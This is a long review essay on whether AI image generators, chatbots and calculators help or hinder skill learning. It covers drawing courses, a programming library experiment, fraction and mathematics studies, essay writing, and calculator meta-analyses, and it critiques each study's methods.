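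The groups may have differed from the start. Students joined the AI group if they had a laptop and agreed to take part, and nobody tested their artistic ability beforehand.

The main difficulty is that the generator drew the AI group's outlines, so a student could score 5.15 out of 6 for lines without being able to draw any of them. Because these students never had to draw an outline without the generator, their marks for lines can't support Alghamdi's conclusion that using AI at the ideas stage does not appear to compromise students' technical skills. The marks for colour are more informative, since both groups did their own painting. Alghamdi acknowledges that the polish of AI-generated designs may explain their slightly higher marks.

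In an animation course at Carnegie Mellon University, 13 students used AI tools to remake an animation they had made without AI in an earlier course, according to the Eberly Center, which supports teaching at the university. Their average mark for aesthetic control rose from 2.33 to 3.00 out of 3, so every student whose work was compared got full marks for the AI version. Their marks for technical control did not reliably change. The Center points out that students were making the same animation for the second time and that the instructor knew which versions involved AI.

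The Carnegie Mellon students also rated their own abilities. Over the semester, their confidence in animating with AI doubled, while their confidence in animating without it stayed the same. They did not make another animation without AI at the end, so we can't tell whether their ability to animate without it changed.

Higher marks are hard to interpret when students use a generator. In an invented example, two students would earn 40 and 60 for drawings they made alone, but both earn 75 when they use a generator. The class average has risen and the gap between the students has closed, but neither has learned anything. If they both earn 80 with the generator at the end of term, the extra five points could come from better drawing, better prompting or an update to the generator.

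*Leveraging GenAI tool in design drawing* (Liu, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that using the image generator Midjourney improved learning outcomes in a first-year architecture course in China, and that students with weaker foundations benefited most. These results are hard to interpret because the main findings do not include a drawing test without Midjourney. The weaker students may have learned faster, but the same pattern would appear if Midjourney had done what they couldn't do. Students who used Midjourney more often also had better outcomes, but they may have been keener students who put more effort into the whole course.

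### How little assisted work reveals about drawing skill

In *Better Technology, Worse Motivation*, Chen, Gong and colleagues (2025) had 219 professional and student artists illustrate two passages from well-known novels, with a limit of 150 minutes per picture. Everyone made the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 could use an image generator, and most did. The other 51, a randomly chosen control group, worked without AI both times. Experts scored all the pictures without knowing how each had been made.

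In the control group, which worked without AI, artists who did well on the first picture tended to do well on the second (a correlation of 0.43). Among those who used the generator, the correlation was 0.13 and could have been due to chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that the generator took over much of the work in which artists differ most, such as drawing technique.

The evidence isn't conclusive, because artists with access to the generator could choose whether to use it, and the control group was so small that the difference between the two correlations is borderline. But if the result holds, a teacher who sees only assisted pictures will have very little idea which students can draw.

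The artists also spent an average of 24 minutes less on their pictures when they had access to the generator. Those who used it reached in 15 minutes the quality that had taken them an hour without it, and further work then improved the picture less. Stopping early makes sense for an illustrator with a deadline, but it gives a student less practice, even at the parts of the work that the generator leaves to them.

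These artists were competing for cash prizes rather than trying to learn, so students on a drawing course might behave differently. The experiment also can't show whether using the generator affected how well artists drew afterwards, because all those who used AI did their unaided work first.

Students' own impressions are a poor substitute for a test. In *Generative AI in creative education*, Shen, Lee and He (2026) studied 133 students on an undergraduate art course, taking their earlier marks into account. Students who used AI more felt better supported and were more likely to think they had gained skills they could use elsewhere. Their final work was no better than that of students who used it less, and their marks had not improved more. Students who let AI produce part of the content got lower marks for authorship, meaning how far the work showed their own decisions.

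Students chose how much AI to use, so the result could be a selection effect. If struggling students used it most, it might have helped them keep up. In addition, the final marks were for projects that could include AI, so the lack of a gain does not show that the students' drawing failed to improve.

In *Impact of Generative AI Integration on Design Sketching Pedagogy in Higher Education*, Wen, Li and colleagues studied the use of Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, in sketching courses in Mianyang, China. They used 486 questionnaires, interviews with 35 students and assessments by three experts. They report that AI helped students produce ideas, express them visually and feel more confident, but also that work became more alike in style and some students came to depend on the tool. There is reason for caution about the study because none of this evidence can replace a drawing that a student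 made alone.

A few other classes have used generators but reported no test of unaided drawing. Tang and Leong (2025), in *Integrating AI-generated art styles into traditional illustration design teaching course*, looked at work and survey answers from 32 design students who illustrated Chinese cultural themes. Still Water, a digital media blog, shows students' pictures of the same invented hoaxes, some made with Stable Diffusion and others with tools such as Photoshop. Both sources compare the finished illustrations.

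In some courses, drawing is only a means to something else. Ceramics students, for example, normally sketch a pot before they make it so that an instructor can comment on the idea. In *AI-assisted design communication in ceramic-crafts education*, Kang, Lee and Hong describe a test of an image generator with 12 first-year ceramics students and nine instructors in South Korea. The students could use it to turn a written description or a rough sketch into a realistic picture. The researchers found that the students communicated their designs more clearly, got better feedback and learned more technical terms.

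In earlier interviews, ceramics students had reported spending an average of 65% of their design time on the technical side of drawing. A generator could save them most of that time. Whether they would lose anything by using one depends on what they want to learn. A potter who can't sketch may do perfectly well, unless years of sketching pots also teach people to notice the curve of a rim. The study was about communication, so it doesn't show whether sketching teaches this.

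### Design fixation

Early research on image generators focused more on ideas than on drawing. In 2024, Samangi Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues published an influential experiment on design fixation, the tendency to repeat features of an example when trying to invent something new. Participants came up with ideas for a chatbot's avatar. *Inkspire (2025)* summarises the results: those who used an image generator became more fixated than those who used an image search engine or worked unaided, and their ideas were fewer, less varied and less original.

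This experiment is about two years old and tested a single short task. It measured the ideas people had while the generator was available, but not whether their drawing changed or whether they remained fixated the next day.

Later work has mostly tried to explain or reduce the effect. In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025), researchers observed people individually as they designed an innovative office chair with two AI tools. The researchers wanted to know whether people notice when the tool itself keeps returning to the same features. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025) proposes ways to structure people's work with a generator so that they both widen and narrow their range of ideas.

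Polished images may encourage people to settle on an idea too soon. *Inkspire* is a design tool meant to counter this fixation by letting designers work through a series of rough sketches, which guide the image generator. If this works, sketching is useful even to people who never want to make a finished drawing, because it leaves an idea vague enough to change.

More recent results have been more favourable to generators. In the advert experiment by Fu and colleagues, five people from the client organisation and 155 online volunteers rated the AI-assisted designs more creative and unconventional than the others, but not more useful. The Umm Al-Qura students who used AI also received more top grades for their ideas. Neither study measured how much people copied from an example, so neither directly contradicts the 2024 result, but they make it unlikely that generators always make people's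 work less original.

Fixation matters less in observational drawing because the aim is to match the object, not to be original. But it could affect how learners build a visual vocabulary. Someone who always starts from a generated picture may keep seeing the same few kinds of face or chair, whereas real chairs are more varied and often stranger.

### Tools that guide the learner's own hand

Software can also help people draw without producing the picture for them. How2Sketch, a system from 2017, turns a three-dimensional model of an object into a step-by-step tutorial for drawing it from a chosen viewpoint. The learner first draws simple boxes and guide lines, then fits the object's outline to them. The system also slightly changes the object's proportions to make its parts easier to position. Its creators tested how easily people could follow the tutorials but did not establish whether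 the tutorials teach people to draw.

Two systems from 2025 use image generators to help people draw. One, for anime illustrations, takes an unfinished sketch and a written description, generates a picture of what the finished illustration might look like, and converts that picture into lines the person can follow. The other, SakugaFlow, divides an illustration into four stages and combines an image generator with a chatbot tutor, which comments on anatomy, perspective and composition at each stage. The learner can go back and revise any step. Nobody seems to have tested whether people draw better on their own after using either system.

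*Children's Digital Art Ability Training System Based on AI-Assisted Learning* reports that children who used a system that trains them in colour and painting scored higher for their painting than a control group. This is weak evidence about image generators, because a system that teaches children about colour is very different from one that paints for them.

Guidance is likely to help learners more than a generator that makes the whole picture. With guidance, they still repeatedly look, draw and correct, so they practise any link between seeing and moving. A tutor's comments could also supply useful facts, such as where the eyes sit in a head.

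Another reason, from Cohn's theory, is that a learner can more easily imitate a generated picture when a tool breaks it into stages, showing which lines to draw first.

But too much guidance could remove the benefit. Someone who follows a guide line exactly is more or less tracing, so they get no practice at judging proportions and angles. How2Sketch has a milder version of this problem because it replaces awkward proportions, which real objects often have, with easier ones. A tool would probably teach more if it let learners draw a part, such as a mug's handle, before showing them how far off it was.

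Learners can also turn an ordinary generator into a drawing exercise by copying its pictures by hand. *Exploring the Usage of Generative AI for Group Project-Based Offline Art Courses (2025)* describes the use of DALL-E in elementary schools. One teacher in the study said that pupils who were not good at drawing could copy images generated from their own ideas, because this would train their basic skills. Another wanted pupils to hand in the generated images with their artwork so that she could see whether they had simply copied them. On Cohn's account, the pupils who copied might learn the most. The study reports the teachers' opinions and does not test the pupils' drawing.

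Some university students have drawn from AI-generated images without a teacher suggesting it. In *Collaborative Hand Drawing to Conceptualize Usable Privacy and Security Research Problems (2026)*, students made drawings by hand to explain research problems in computer security. When the researchers asked them later, some said they had given an AI tool a concept, refined the image it produced and then drawn it themselves. The researchers had not expected this and left the question of how it affected what the students gained to future work.

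Copying a generated picture by hand probably trains much the same skills as copying a comic, and neither gives practice in drawing solid objects from observation.

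## Experiments on AI and learning in other skills

The trials with image generators do not test people without AI afterwards, but experiments on programming, mathematics and writing often do. In some of these experiments, people who had used a chatbot did worse on that test than those who had not, and in others they did better.

### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant while learning Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, including a timer that prints every passing second while other code runs. The assistant could see their work and could write both programs correctly if asked.

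Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. Researchers often express a gap like this as Cohen's *d*, which divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores are spread:

*d* = (average without AI − average with AI) / standard deviation

Programmers without AI scored an average of 4.15 points higher on the 27-point quiz. That is 15% of the marks, slightly less than the 17% that Shen and Tamkin report. The effect size, *d*, was 0.74, so the standard deviation was about 5.6 points. If scores follow a bell curve, the average programmer without AI did better than about 77% of those with it. With only 52 people in the study, the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3.

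The AI group was not reliably faster, partly because some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions for the assistant.

Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they had to fix their own mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group, and the groups' quiz scores differed most on questions about finding errors. Gombrich likewise thought correction was important in drawing.

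### Six ways of using the assistant

Some programmers with AI learned as much as those without it. Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the programmers with AI into six groups after watching recordings of their screens.

| What they did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had AI write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
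| Kept asking AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The programmers who asked for explanations did about as well as the group without AI, or better. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better at learning new libraries.

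The two highest scorers had the AI write their code, but the quiz tested whether people understood Trio and had no questions that required writing code. Someone can understand a program they couldn't have written, so these scores don't show that people can skip doing the work themselves as long as they study the result. The equivalent for drawing would be a quiz about where the shadows fall on a mug. A learner who questioned a chatbot about generated pictures might do well on that quiz and still draw the mug badly.

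Some programmers retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. They took longer, but their quiz scores were no better. This is slight evidence against the idea that pupils can learn to draw by copying generated pictures. But retyping is more like tracing than freehand copying, because the typist already knows how to make every letter and only has to type them in the same order, while someone copying a face freehand has to judge where each line goes.

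### Practice problems with the answers to hand

Bastani and colleagues ran a much larger experiment in Turkish schools, published in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to Knowledge at Wharton, three groups totalling nearly 1,000 high school students practised mathematics: one with an ordinary chatbot, one with a version that gave hints written with teachers' input, and one with only traditional resources such as textbooks.

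During practice, the students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, but they scored 17% lower on the exam that followed, which they took without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints avoided at least part of this loss. Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, point out that the exam took place within the same 90-minute session and that the chatbot already had the practice questions, which made it easy to get answers without thinking.

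In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tested adults on fractions. One group had a chatbot beside the practice problems and could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used AI solved 57% of them, compared with 74% for people who had not.

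That comparison was biased against the AI group. To screen out people who couldn't do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the chatbot could pass by asking it for the answers. The researchers excluded 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it, so more of the weaker participants remained in the AI group. When they repeated the experiment with 585 people and screened them before anyone had AI, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

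Liu and colleagues also measured persistence by counting how often people skipped a problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so skipping a problem meant choosing not to try it. In the first experiment, the AI group skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%. When the experiment was repeated, they skipped 10% and 7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A loss of persistence would matter a lot in drawing, because a careful portrait can take thousands of rounds of looking and correcting. Someone who expects a finished picture in seconds may give up on a pencil drawing after ten minutes. However, the research on fractions provides only weak evidence of such a loss, and the participants earned a flat fee, so they had little reason to persist.

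In the repeat experiment, 61% of the people with access to AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 89% for the few who had not used it. Comparing these groups is risky, because the control group also worked without AI and solved only 77%. People who choose not to use a chatbot that would give them the answers are probably more able or more determined than average.

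These adults had learned fractions at school, so their lower scores do not show that they failed to acquire a skill. Ten minutes is also too short to lose much skill. They may instead have been less warmed up than the control group, or less willing to make an effort after the help ended.

### Trying a puzzle before asking for help

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults put six objects in order by following a set of logical rules. During the middle 20 minutes, two of the three groups could press a button labelled as AI help, which revealed the correct place of one object. Each press deducted a fraction of a point, and the deduction was smaller in one group than in the other. The button did not use a real AI, and the help it gave was always correct.

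In the final puzzles, which had no help button, all three groups placed about the same number of objects correctly. The group that had had cheap help averaged 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group that had never had help and 87 for the group that had had expensive help. On a score combining speed and accuracy, the cheap-help group improved less than the group without help, but the difference could have been due to chance.

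Wu and colleagues also measured what share of their time people spent working alone before asking for help. Those who worked alone for longer improved more. How often they pressed the button made no difference once the researchers accounted for people's starting ability. People chose how long to work before asking, so patience or interest in puzzles could explain the greater improvement. Still, the finding fits the suggestion that a drawing tool would teach more if learners drew the mug's handle before it showed them the right shape.

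### Students who learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain in learning from AI use. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI they liked. All the students then took a short test without AI. A week later, they took another test, which they had not known about beforehand, and wrote a new essay, both without AI.

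On the first test, the students who could use AI averaged about 64% and the others 56%, a lead of 0.28 standard deviations. Some of this lead may have come from cheating, since students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules by looking things up. When Contractor and Reyes left out students who cheated, the lead fell to between 0.15 and 0.27 standard deviations, depending on how they identified the cheating.

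A week later, nobody broke the rules, and the AI group was still ahead by 0.21 standard deviations (*p* = 0.07). Their unaided essays were also better, by 0.24 standard deviations (*p* = 0.08). Either difference could be due to chance, but together they make it unlikely that AI had done these students much harm.

The researchers read the students' conversations with ChatGPT to see how they had used it. Of those who used it, 61% only asked for help, mostly explanations of concepts, 9% only had it do the work, and the rest did both. On the test a week later, students who had used it as a tutor scored 0.24 standard deviations above the control group, while those who had it write for them scored 0.24 below.

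The second figure is very uncertain, because 9% of the users is probably only six or seven people. Their essays fell from far above the control group's in the first session to slightly below them in the second. But AI had written much of the first essay, so the fall was mostly due to losing its help. It doesn't show that they learned less than they would have without AI.

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of 14 other experiments on AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations. This doesn't mean that an ordinary chatbot usually helps people learn, because many studies in this field use tutors designed to guide students or withhold answers. In *StudentBench* (2026), for example, 2,383 people prepared for the GRE, an admissions test for graduate schools, with human or AI tutors, and both groups improved by about the same amount.

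Unlike an image generator, which does the work for the learner, an AI tutor gives students work to do. The tutor's closest equivalent in drawing is software that comments on the learner's own sketch.

### Cover letters and learning from an example

The tutoring results are compatible with the usual view of practice, in which people learn through effort and AI does harm when it removes that effort. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) challenges that view more directly. The researchers randomly assigned people to practise writing cover letters with or without an AI tool, and gave them a writing test a day later. Those who had practised with AI improved more than those who had practised without it, although they had spent less time, typed less and felt that they had made less effort. Other people, asked to predict the result, had expected the AI group to do worse.

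In a second experiment, some people only looked at a cover letter written by AI, which they couldn't edit. They did as well on the test as those who had used the AI tool, and both groups did better than people who had practised on their own. The benefit therefore seems to have come from seeing a good letter. If drawing worked the same way, learners could improve by looking at good generated pictures, and drawing from observation might be a poor use of their time.

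This is the strongest evidence against the claim that people always need effortful practice. Help from the AI during the test can't explain the result, and the people who just read a letter made about as little effort as anyone who wanted to learn could.

But the people who practised alone had no example to compare their letters with. They could easily have repeated the same mistakes, such as listing their duties without saying why they wanted the job. The experiment shows that a good example can help more than a session of practice without one. Drawing from observation differs from practising cover letters alone because a person drawing a mug can always compare the drawing with the mug.

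The participants also had years of practice at forming sentences. Many probably just lacked an idea of what a good cover letter contains, which they could get from a single example. Some of drawing can be learned this way too, such as where the eyes belong in a face, but most adults still draw badly after decades of looking at good pictures.

However, an adult who has glanced at thousands of pictures was not usually trying to learn from them. The cover-letter writers saw an example while working on the same kind of task, when they had a reason to notice what was good about it. A researcher could test this in drawing by having beginners draw a mug and then showing half of them a good drawing of the same mug from the same viewpoint. The other half would spend that time drawing the mug again. The next day, everyone would draw a different mug. If those who saw the example did better, looking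 at a good drawing would help more than another attempt, at least at the start.

### Exam results since ChatGPT

Experiments that last an hour can't show what happens when students use AI for years. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) looked for a long-term effect in the records of ALEKS, an online mathematics platform in the United States. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graphing problems, in which students read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. Anything that made students worse at mathematics in general, such as school closures during the pandemic, should have affected both kinds of problem.

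After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, college students spent less and less time on word problems compared with graphing problems. The difference reached 27% after nearly three years. It was 31% among high school students, but ten-year-olds showed no detectable change. When college applicants took placement tests under supervision, their time on word problems did not fall.

The researchers then looked at how well people did when they retook the placement test after a chance to practise. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graphing problems. On unsupervised tests, those odds rose by 85%, presumably because some people used AI during the test.

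FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* gives a more dramatic version, in which students went from getting about 80% of the supervised word problems right to about 60%, while their results on graphing problems did not decline. The column cites a chart in the preprint and equates this drop with the 25% fall in odds, but the two figures don't match. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one:

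- at 80% correct, the odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4
- at 60% correct, the odds are 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5, a fall of more than 60%
- odds 25% below 4 are 3, which means 75% correct

The preprint's main estimate is therefore equivalent to a fall from 80% to about 75%, though the second figure could be anywhere from about 69% to just under 80%. The chart shows simple yearly averages, whereas the estimate allows for differences between questions and for changes that also affected graphing problems. The estimate's smaller fall is therefore the better guide to what AI may have done.

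Even this estimate is indirect, because Rismanchian and colleagues could not see who used AI, and the records of study time and the placement tests came from different groups of people. It is hard to think of another reason why results would fall under supervision and rise without it, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Strömberg and colleagues combined a survey of 26,811 secondary students in one Chinese county with up to three years of individual homework and exam records. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the average time they spent on an assignment fell from 64 minutes to about 45. Within six months, their scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20% compared with those of students who never used AI.

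Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly. The full losses of 24% and 18% appeared only among students who had used AI for about two years. Few students in the county had started that early, so these estimates depend on a small and perhaps unusual group. But if the pattern is right, experiments that end after a week could miss most of the harm.

The students chose when to start using AI, and some may have turned to it because they were already losing interest in school. Strömberg and colleagues argue against this explanation because exam scores had not begun to fall before students started using AI, and drops as large as theirs were extremely rare among students who didn't use it. The fall in monthly exam scores is still surprisingly large, at 1.4 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 by the more usual method of looking at one subject at a time. The 0.7 figure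 is about as large as the loss among Shen and Tamkin's programmers.

About four in five of the AI users finished their homework so quickly and with such good marks that they were probably having AI do it. The losses were concentrated among these students. Exam results were about the same for students who didn't use AI and those who used it but spent as long on their homework as everyone else.

### Why the results differ

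In the table, "SD" means standard deviations, and the results compare people who had used AI with people who had not, unless otherwise noted.

| Skill | Sample | Kind of use | Delay before the test | Result without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code library | 52 programmers | Chatbot that could write the code | None | 0.74 SD worse |
| School mathematics | Nearly 1,000 students | Chatbot that could give answers | Same session | 17% worse |
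| Fractions | 585 adults | Chatbot that could give answers | None | 71% correct, against 77% |
| Logic puzzles | 124 adults | Button that revealed part of the answer | A short break | As accurate, but slower if help had been cheap |
| Knowledge of a technical topic | 211 students | Any AI, in a fixed time | Minutes, then a week | 0.28 SD better, then 0.21 SD |
| Cover letters | Writers in two experiments | Tool that helped write the letter | One day in the first experiment | Better |
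| Placement-test mathematics | 6,698 answers | Not observed | After a chance to practise | Odds of a right answer down 25%, relative to graphing problems |
| School subjects | 26,811 students | Their own choice, mostly for homework | Months to about two years | 20% worse in monthly exams |

Both gains and losses appeared within minutes, so the delay doesn't explain why some groups gained and others lost. How people used AI explains more. People who asked for answers tended to do worse than those who asked for explanations, but people usually chose how to use it, so the two groups may have differed to begin with.

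Experiments that steer people towards one use or the other avoid this problem. Contractor and Reyes found six, which used methods such as a tutor that withheld answers or a requirement to take notes. In four, steering people away from having AI do the work improved their unaided scores. In the Turkish schools, for example, students whose chatbot gave hints scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on the exam than those with the ordinary chatbot. In the other two, a specially designed tutor taught people no more than ChatGPT did, and written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results.

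The studies also differ in what students did with the time they saved. At Middlebury, both groups worked for nearly all of the 35 minutes. The students with AI spent a smaller share of that time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which probably helped them on a test of facts. The Chinese students could stop when their homework was done, and most stopped early. A drawing student who uses a generator for the background of a picture might likewise spend the time saved on the figure or stop early.

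It also matters whether AI takes over the skill that the test measures. The Middlebury students could hand over some of the writing and still learn about gene editing, because writing the essay was only one way to learn about the subject. The Turkish students handed over solving equations, which was the skill they were then tested on. An image generator can do much less harm to someone learning about composition than to someone learning observational drawing, because the second person wants to practise judging shapes and putting them on paper.

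### From code and fractions to drawing

The losses in these experiments should carry over to drawing when a learner uses a generator in place of practice they would otherwise have done. A student who hands in generated still lifes for homework is much like one who pastes word problems into an AI tool. The graphing problems, which students had to work through themselves, may be a better comparison for a life-drawing class, where the teacher can see whether students are drawing.

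The gains are harder to extend to image generators. Chatbots helped people mainly by giving explanations or examples. An image generator can provide examples, but it doesn't usually explain why the rim of a mug looks flatter from one side, or point out that the learner has drawn it too round. A chatbot that can interpret pictures could do both, and a learner who used one to get criticism of their drawings would be more like the Middlebury students who used AI as a tutor.

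Most of the experiments tested people within minutes, and the longest delay was a week. Such short periods may be long enough to learn seven ideas about a code library, but the Pratt students took months to improve their drawing. The Chinese records cover a more suitable period, but they lack random assignment.

The participants in these experiments typed, clicked and read, using their hands only to record what they had already worked out, so none of the tasks trained the hand and eye together. Drawing may also train people to turn what they see into movements, as the Dartmouth students' progress suggests.

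A chatbot can explain in words much of what a programmer would learn from an error message, but it can't teach the link between seeing and moving that way. Learners who have a generator do all the drawing may therefore lose more than the programmers did, and good explanations would make up for less of the loss.

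## Calculators in school mathematics

Electronic calculators reached classrooms in the 1970s, so researchers have had much longer to study them than chatbots or image generators. The early fears about calculators resemble current ones about AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Educators Adding Up Benefits of Calculators*, some American parents and teachers worried in 1987 that children would depend on the machines and never properly learn the four basic operations, which would mean failing to acquire skills rather than losing existing ones.

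Arithmetic is a different skill from drawing, and a calculator does much less than an image generator, but many calculator studies include a test that students take without a calculator.

### What the pupil still has to do

Suppose a pupil has to work out how many seats there are in a hall with 24 rows of 38. With or without a calculator, the pupil must realise that the problem calls for multiplication. Without one, they must also do the multiplication themselves, either in columns on paper or mentally, by taking 24 × 40 = 960 and subtracting 24 × 2 = 48 to get 912.

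The pupil should also judge whether the answer is plausible. If they press the plus key by mistake and get 62, they can spot the error by estimating that the answer should be a little under 1,000. Estimating takes some arithmetic, so a pupil who had never learned any would struggle to check the calculator. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* suggests that teachers could show pupils how to estimate a tricky calculation before they use a calculator for the exact answer.

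### Tests with and without the calculator

In 1980, Roberts reviewed 34 studies in *The Impact of Electronic Calculators on Educational Performance*. Typically, some classes used calculators in their mathematics lessons and others did not. For example, *Effectiveness of using hand-held calculators for learning decimal quantities* describes a 25-day study of 175 students in six sixth-grade classes. All six classes studied the same content, but four had calculators and two had only pencil and paper.

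A meta-analysis combines the results of many such studies into an average effect, usually giving more weight to larger or more precise studies. If a study of 200 pupils found an effect of 0.3 standard deviations and a study of 100 pupils found none, the average weighted by number of pupils would be 0.2.

Hembree and Dessart's 1986 meta-analysis covered 79 calculator studies, and Ellington's 2003 meta-analysis covered 54. *Improving Mathematics in Key Stages Two and Three* (Hodgen, Foster and colleagues, 2018), a review for the Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity, summarises their main results. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations, with the number of studies in brackets. A positive figure means that pupils taught with calculators did better.

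| Outcome | Hembree and Dessart | Ellington |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation, tested without a calculator | 0.14 (57) | −0.02 (14) |
| Calculation, tested with a calculator | 0.64 (29) | 0.32 (19) |
| Problem solving | 0.20 (33) | 0.22 (12) |
| Attitude to mathematics | 0.19 (56) | 0.20 (12) |

Pupils taught with calculators were roughly as good as other pupils at calculating without them. On tests taken without calculators, the average pupil taught with one did better than about 55% of the other pupils in Hembree and Dessart's analysis, and about half of them in Ellington's.

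The effects were much larger when pupils could use their calculators in the test. Most of the gain disappeared when they couldn't, so anyone who saw only the results with calculators would have greatly overestimated how much pupils' arithmetic had improved. A drawing teacher who marks only AI-assisted pictures could similarly overestimate how much learners' own drawing has improved.

Hodgen and colleagues rate the strength of this evidence as high, but it has gaps. Most of Ellington's studies tested pupils right after the lessons, and too few tested them again later to show whether they remembered what they had learned. The Chinese school records suggest that a loss can take about two years to show in full, so a short calculator study could miss it. About 41% of Ellington's studies were about graphing calculators, which pupils mostly use for algebra, usually after they have learned their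 times tables. Neither meta-analysis includes any studies from after 2002.

Pupils in the comparison groups may also have used calculators. Cambridge Mathematics (2017) points out that many pupils' access to a calculator at home probably depends on their family's circumstances. If pupils in the pencil-and-paper classes did their homework on a calculator, the studies compared more calculator use with less. Researchers would have the same problem with a drawing class that bans image generators, because the students could still use them at home.

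### The exception in fourth grade

Hembree and Dessart found one grade in which calculators seemed to do harm. In seven studies of fourth-graders, who are nine or ten, pupils who had used calculators scored 0.15 standard deviations lower on calculation tests taken without them. The average calculator user scored higher than only about 44% of the pupils who had not used one.

This could be a fluke, because looking at many grades separately is likely to turn up an odd result in one of them. Another plausible explanation is that American schools at the time generally expected children to master their multiplication facts in fourth grade, so the calculator may have replaced practice just when pupils needed it most.

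Hodgen's comparison of countries' results in the 2007 round of TIMSS, an international mathematics test, supports this a little. Children of about the same age did worse in countries that let them use calculators freely than in countries that restricted or banned them. Pupils four years older did better in countries with unrestricted use than in countries with a ban. However, countries differ in many other ways, including how they teach arithmetic.

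How often children use calculators may matter too. In a five-year English study, pupils whose teachers allowed calculators on most days had lower attainment, but so did pupils who rarely got to use them. This doesn't show that daily use causes harm, because teachers may hand out calculators more often to classes that are already struggling. The Education Endowment Foundation's *What maths teachers need to know about pupils using calculators* advises regular but not daily use in primary school.

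If the fourth-grade result is real, a calculator does the most harm while a child is still learning the skill it replaces. People start drawing at any age, so an adult who takes it up at 40 is at that stage too. An image generator that did their exercises for them could do more harm then than after a few years of practice.

### Calculators alongside mental arithmetic

From 1985 to 1989, the Calculator-Aware Number project in England gave primary school children free access to calculators and changed how they learned arithmetic. Teachers encouraged pupils to develop their own mental methods, taught them to break numbers into easier parts, and expected them to decide sensibly when to use the calculator.

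In 1998, Ruthven compared pupils who had attended project schools with pupils from other schools. Hodgen and colleagues report that the project pupils understood arithmetic better and were more fluent in it. They also used calculators less often and worked things out mentally more often. Cambridge Mathematics, however, says that the project had no clear overall effect on pupils' later results.

Neither account suggests that the calculators did any harm. But any benefit could have come from differences in the teaching. Teachers in the other schools concentrated on standard written methods, and daily rounds of quick questions gave pupils the idea that they should do mental arithmetic fast or give up.

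A drawing teacher could try something similar by letting students use an image generator whenever they like, while teaching them to measure angles against a pencil held at arm's length. If the students ended up drawing well, the lessons would be the likely reason, and the teacher would have learned only that students can use a generator and still learn to draw.

### Practising before or after getting the tool

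Vanderbilt University's *Calculator + math skills = A-OK* (2008) describes an experiment by Bethany Rittle-Johnson and Alexander Kmicikewycz that tested whether children learn less when a calculator gives them the answers. Third-graders spent one class period on multiplication problems. Some worked out the answers themselves, while others read them from a calculator, and everyone used a calculator to check. They all then took a multiplication test that included problems they hadn't practised.

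Children who knew few multiplication facts did better on the test if they had worked out the answers themselves. For those who already knew some, the type of practice made no difference. This is consistent with Hembree and Dessart's analysis, in which low-attaining pupils with calculators did 0.11 standard deviations worse on unaided tests, though that difference could be due to chance.

The children with calculators also completed more problems and made fewer errors during practice, so a teacher watching the lesson could have thought they were learning more.

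Rittle-Johnson concluded that children should learn to calculate for themselves before using calculators. This is sensible advice, but the experiment didn't vary which came first. It compared children who happened to know more with those who knew less, and the two groups probably differed in other ways too. Children who already knew their tables also had less to gain from any kind of practice.

Pyke, LeFevre and Isaacs (2008), in *Why Do The Math?*, ran a more tightly controlled experiment with 32 undergraduates. The students did "alphabet arithmetic", in which A + 4 = E because E is four letters after A. They could all work out the answers by counting, but none had memorised them. Each student practised six problems with a calculator made for the purpose and six others without it, 36 times each. After each round of practice, they took a test without the calculator.

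| | Practised with calculator | Practised without |
|---|---|---|
| Correct during practice | 99.4% | 92.6% |
| Students' own estimate of how many of the six they had memorised | 3.9 | 3.3 |
| Correct on the test, including new problems | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| Practised problems they said they answered from memory on the test | 48% | 70% |

After practising with the calculator, students thought they had memorised more answers, but they remembered fewer. Pyke and colleagues suggest that the students mistook recognising an answer on the calculator for being able to produce it. A learner using an image generator could easily make the same mistake. They may see that a generated hand looks right and feel that they more or less know how to draw one.

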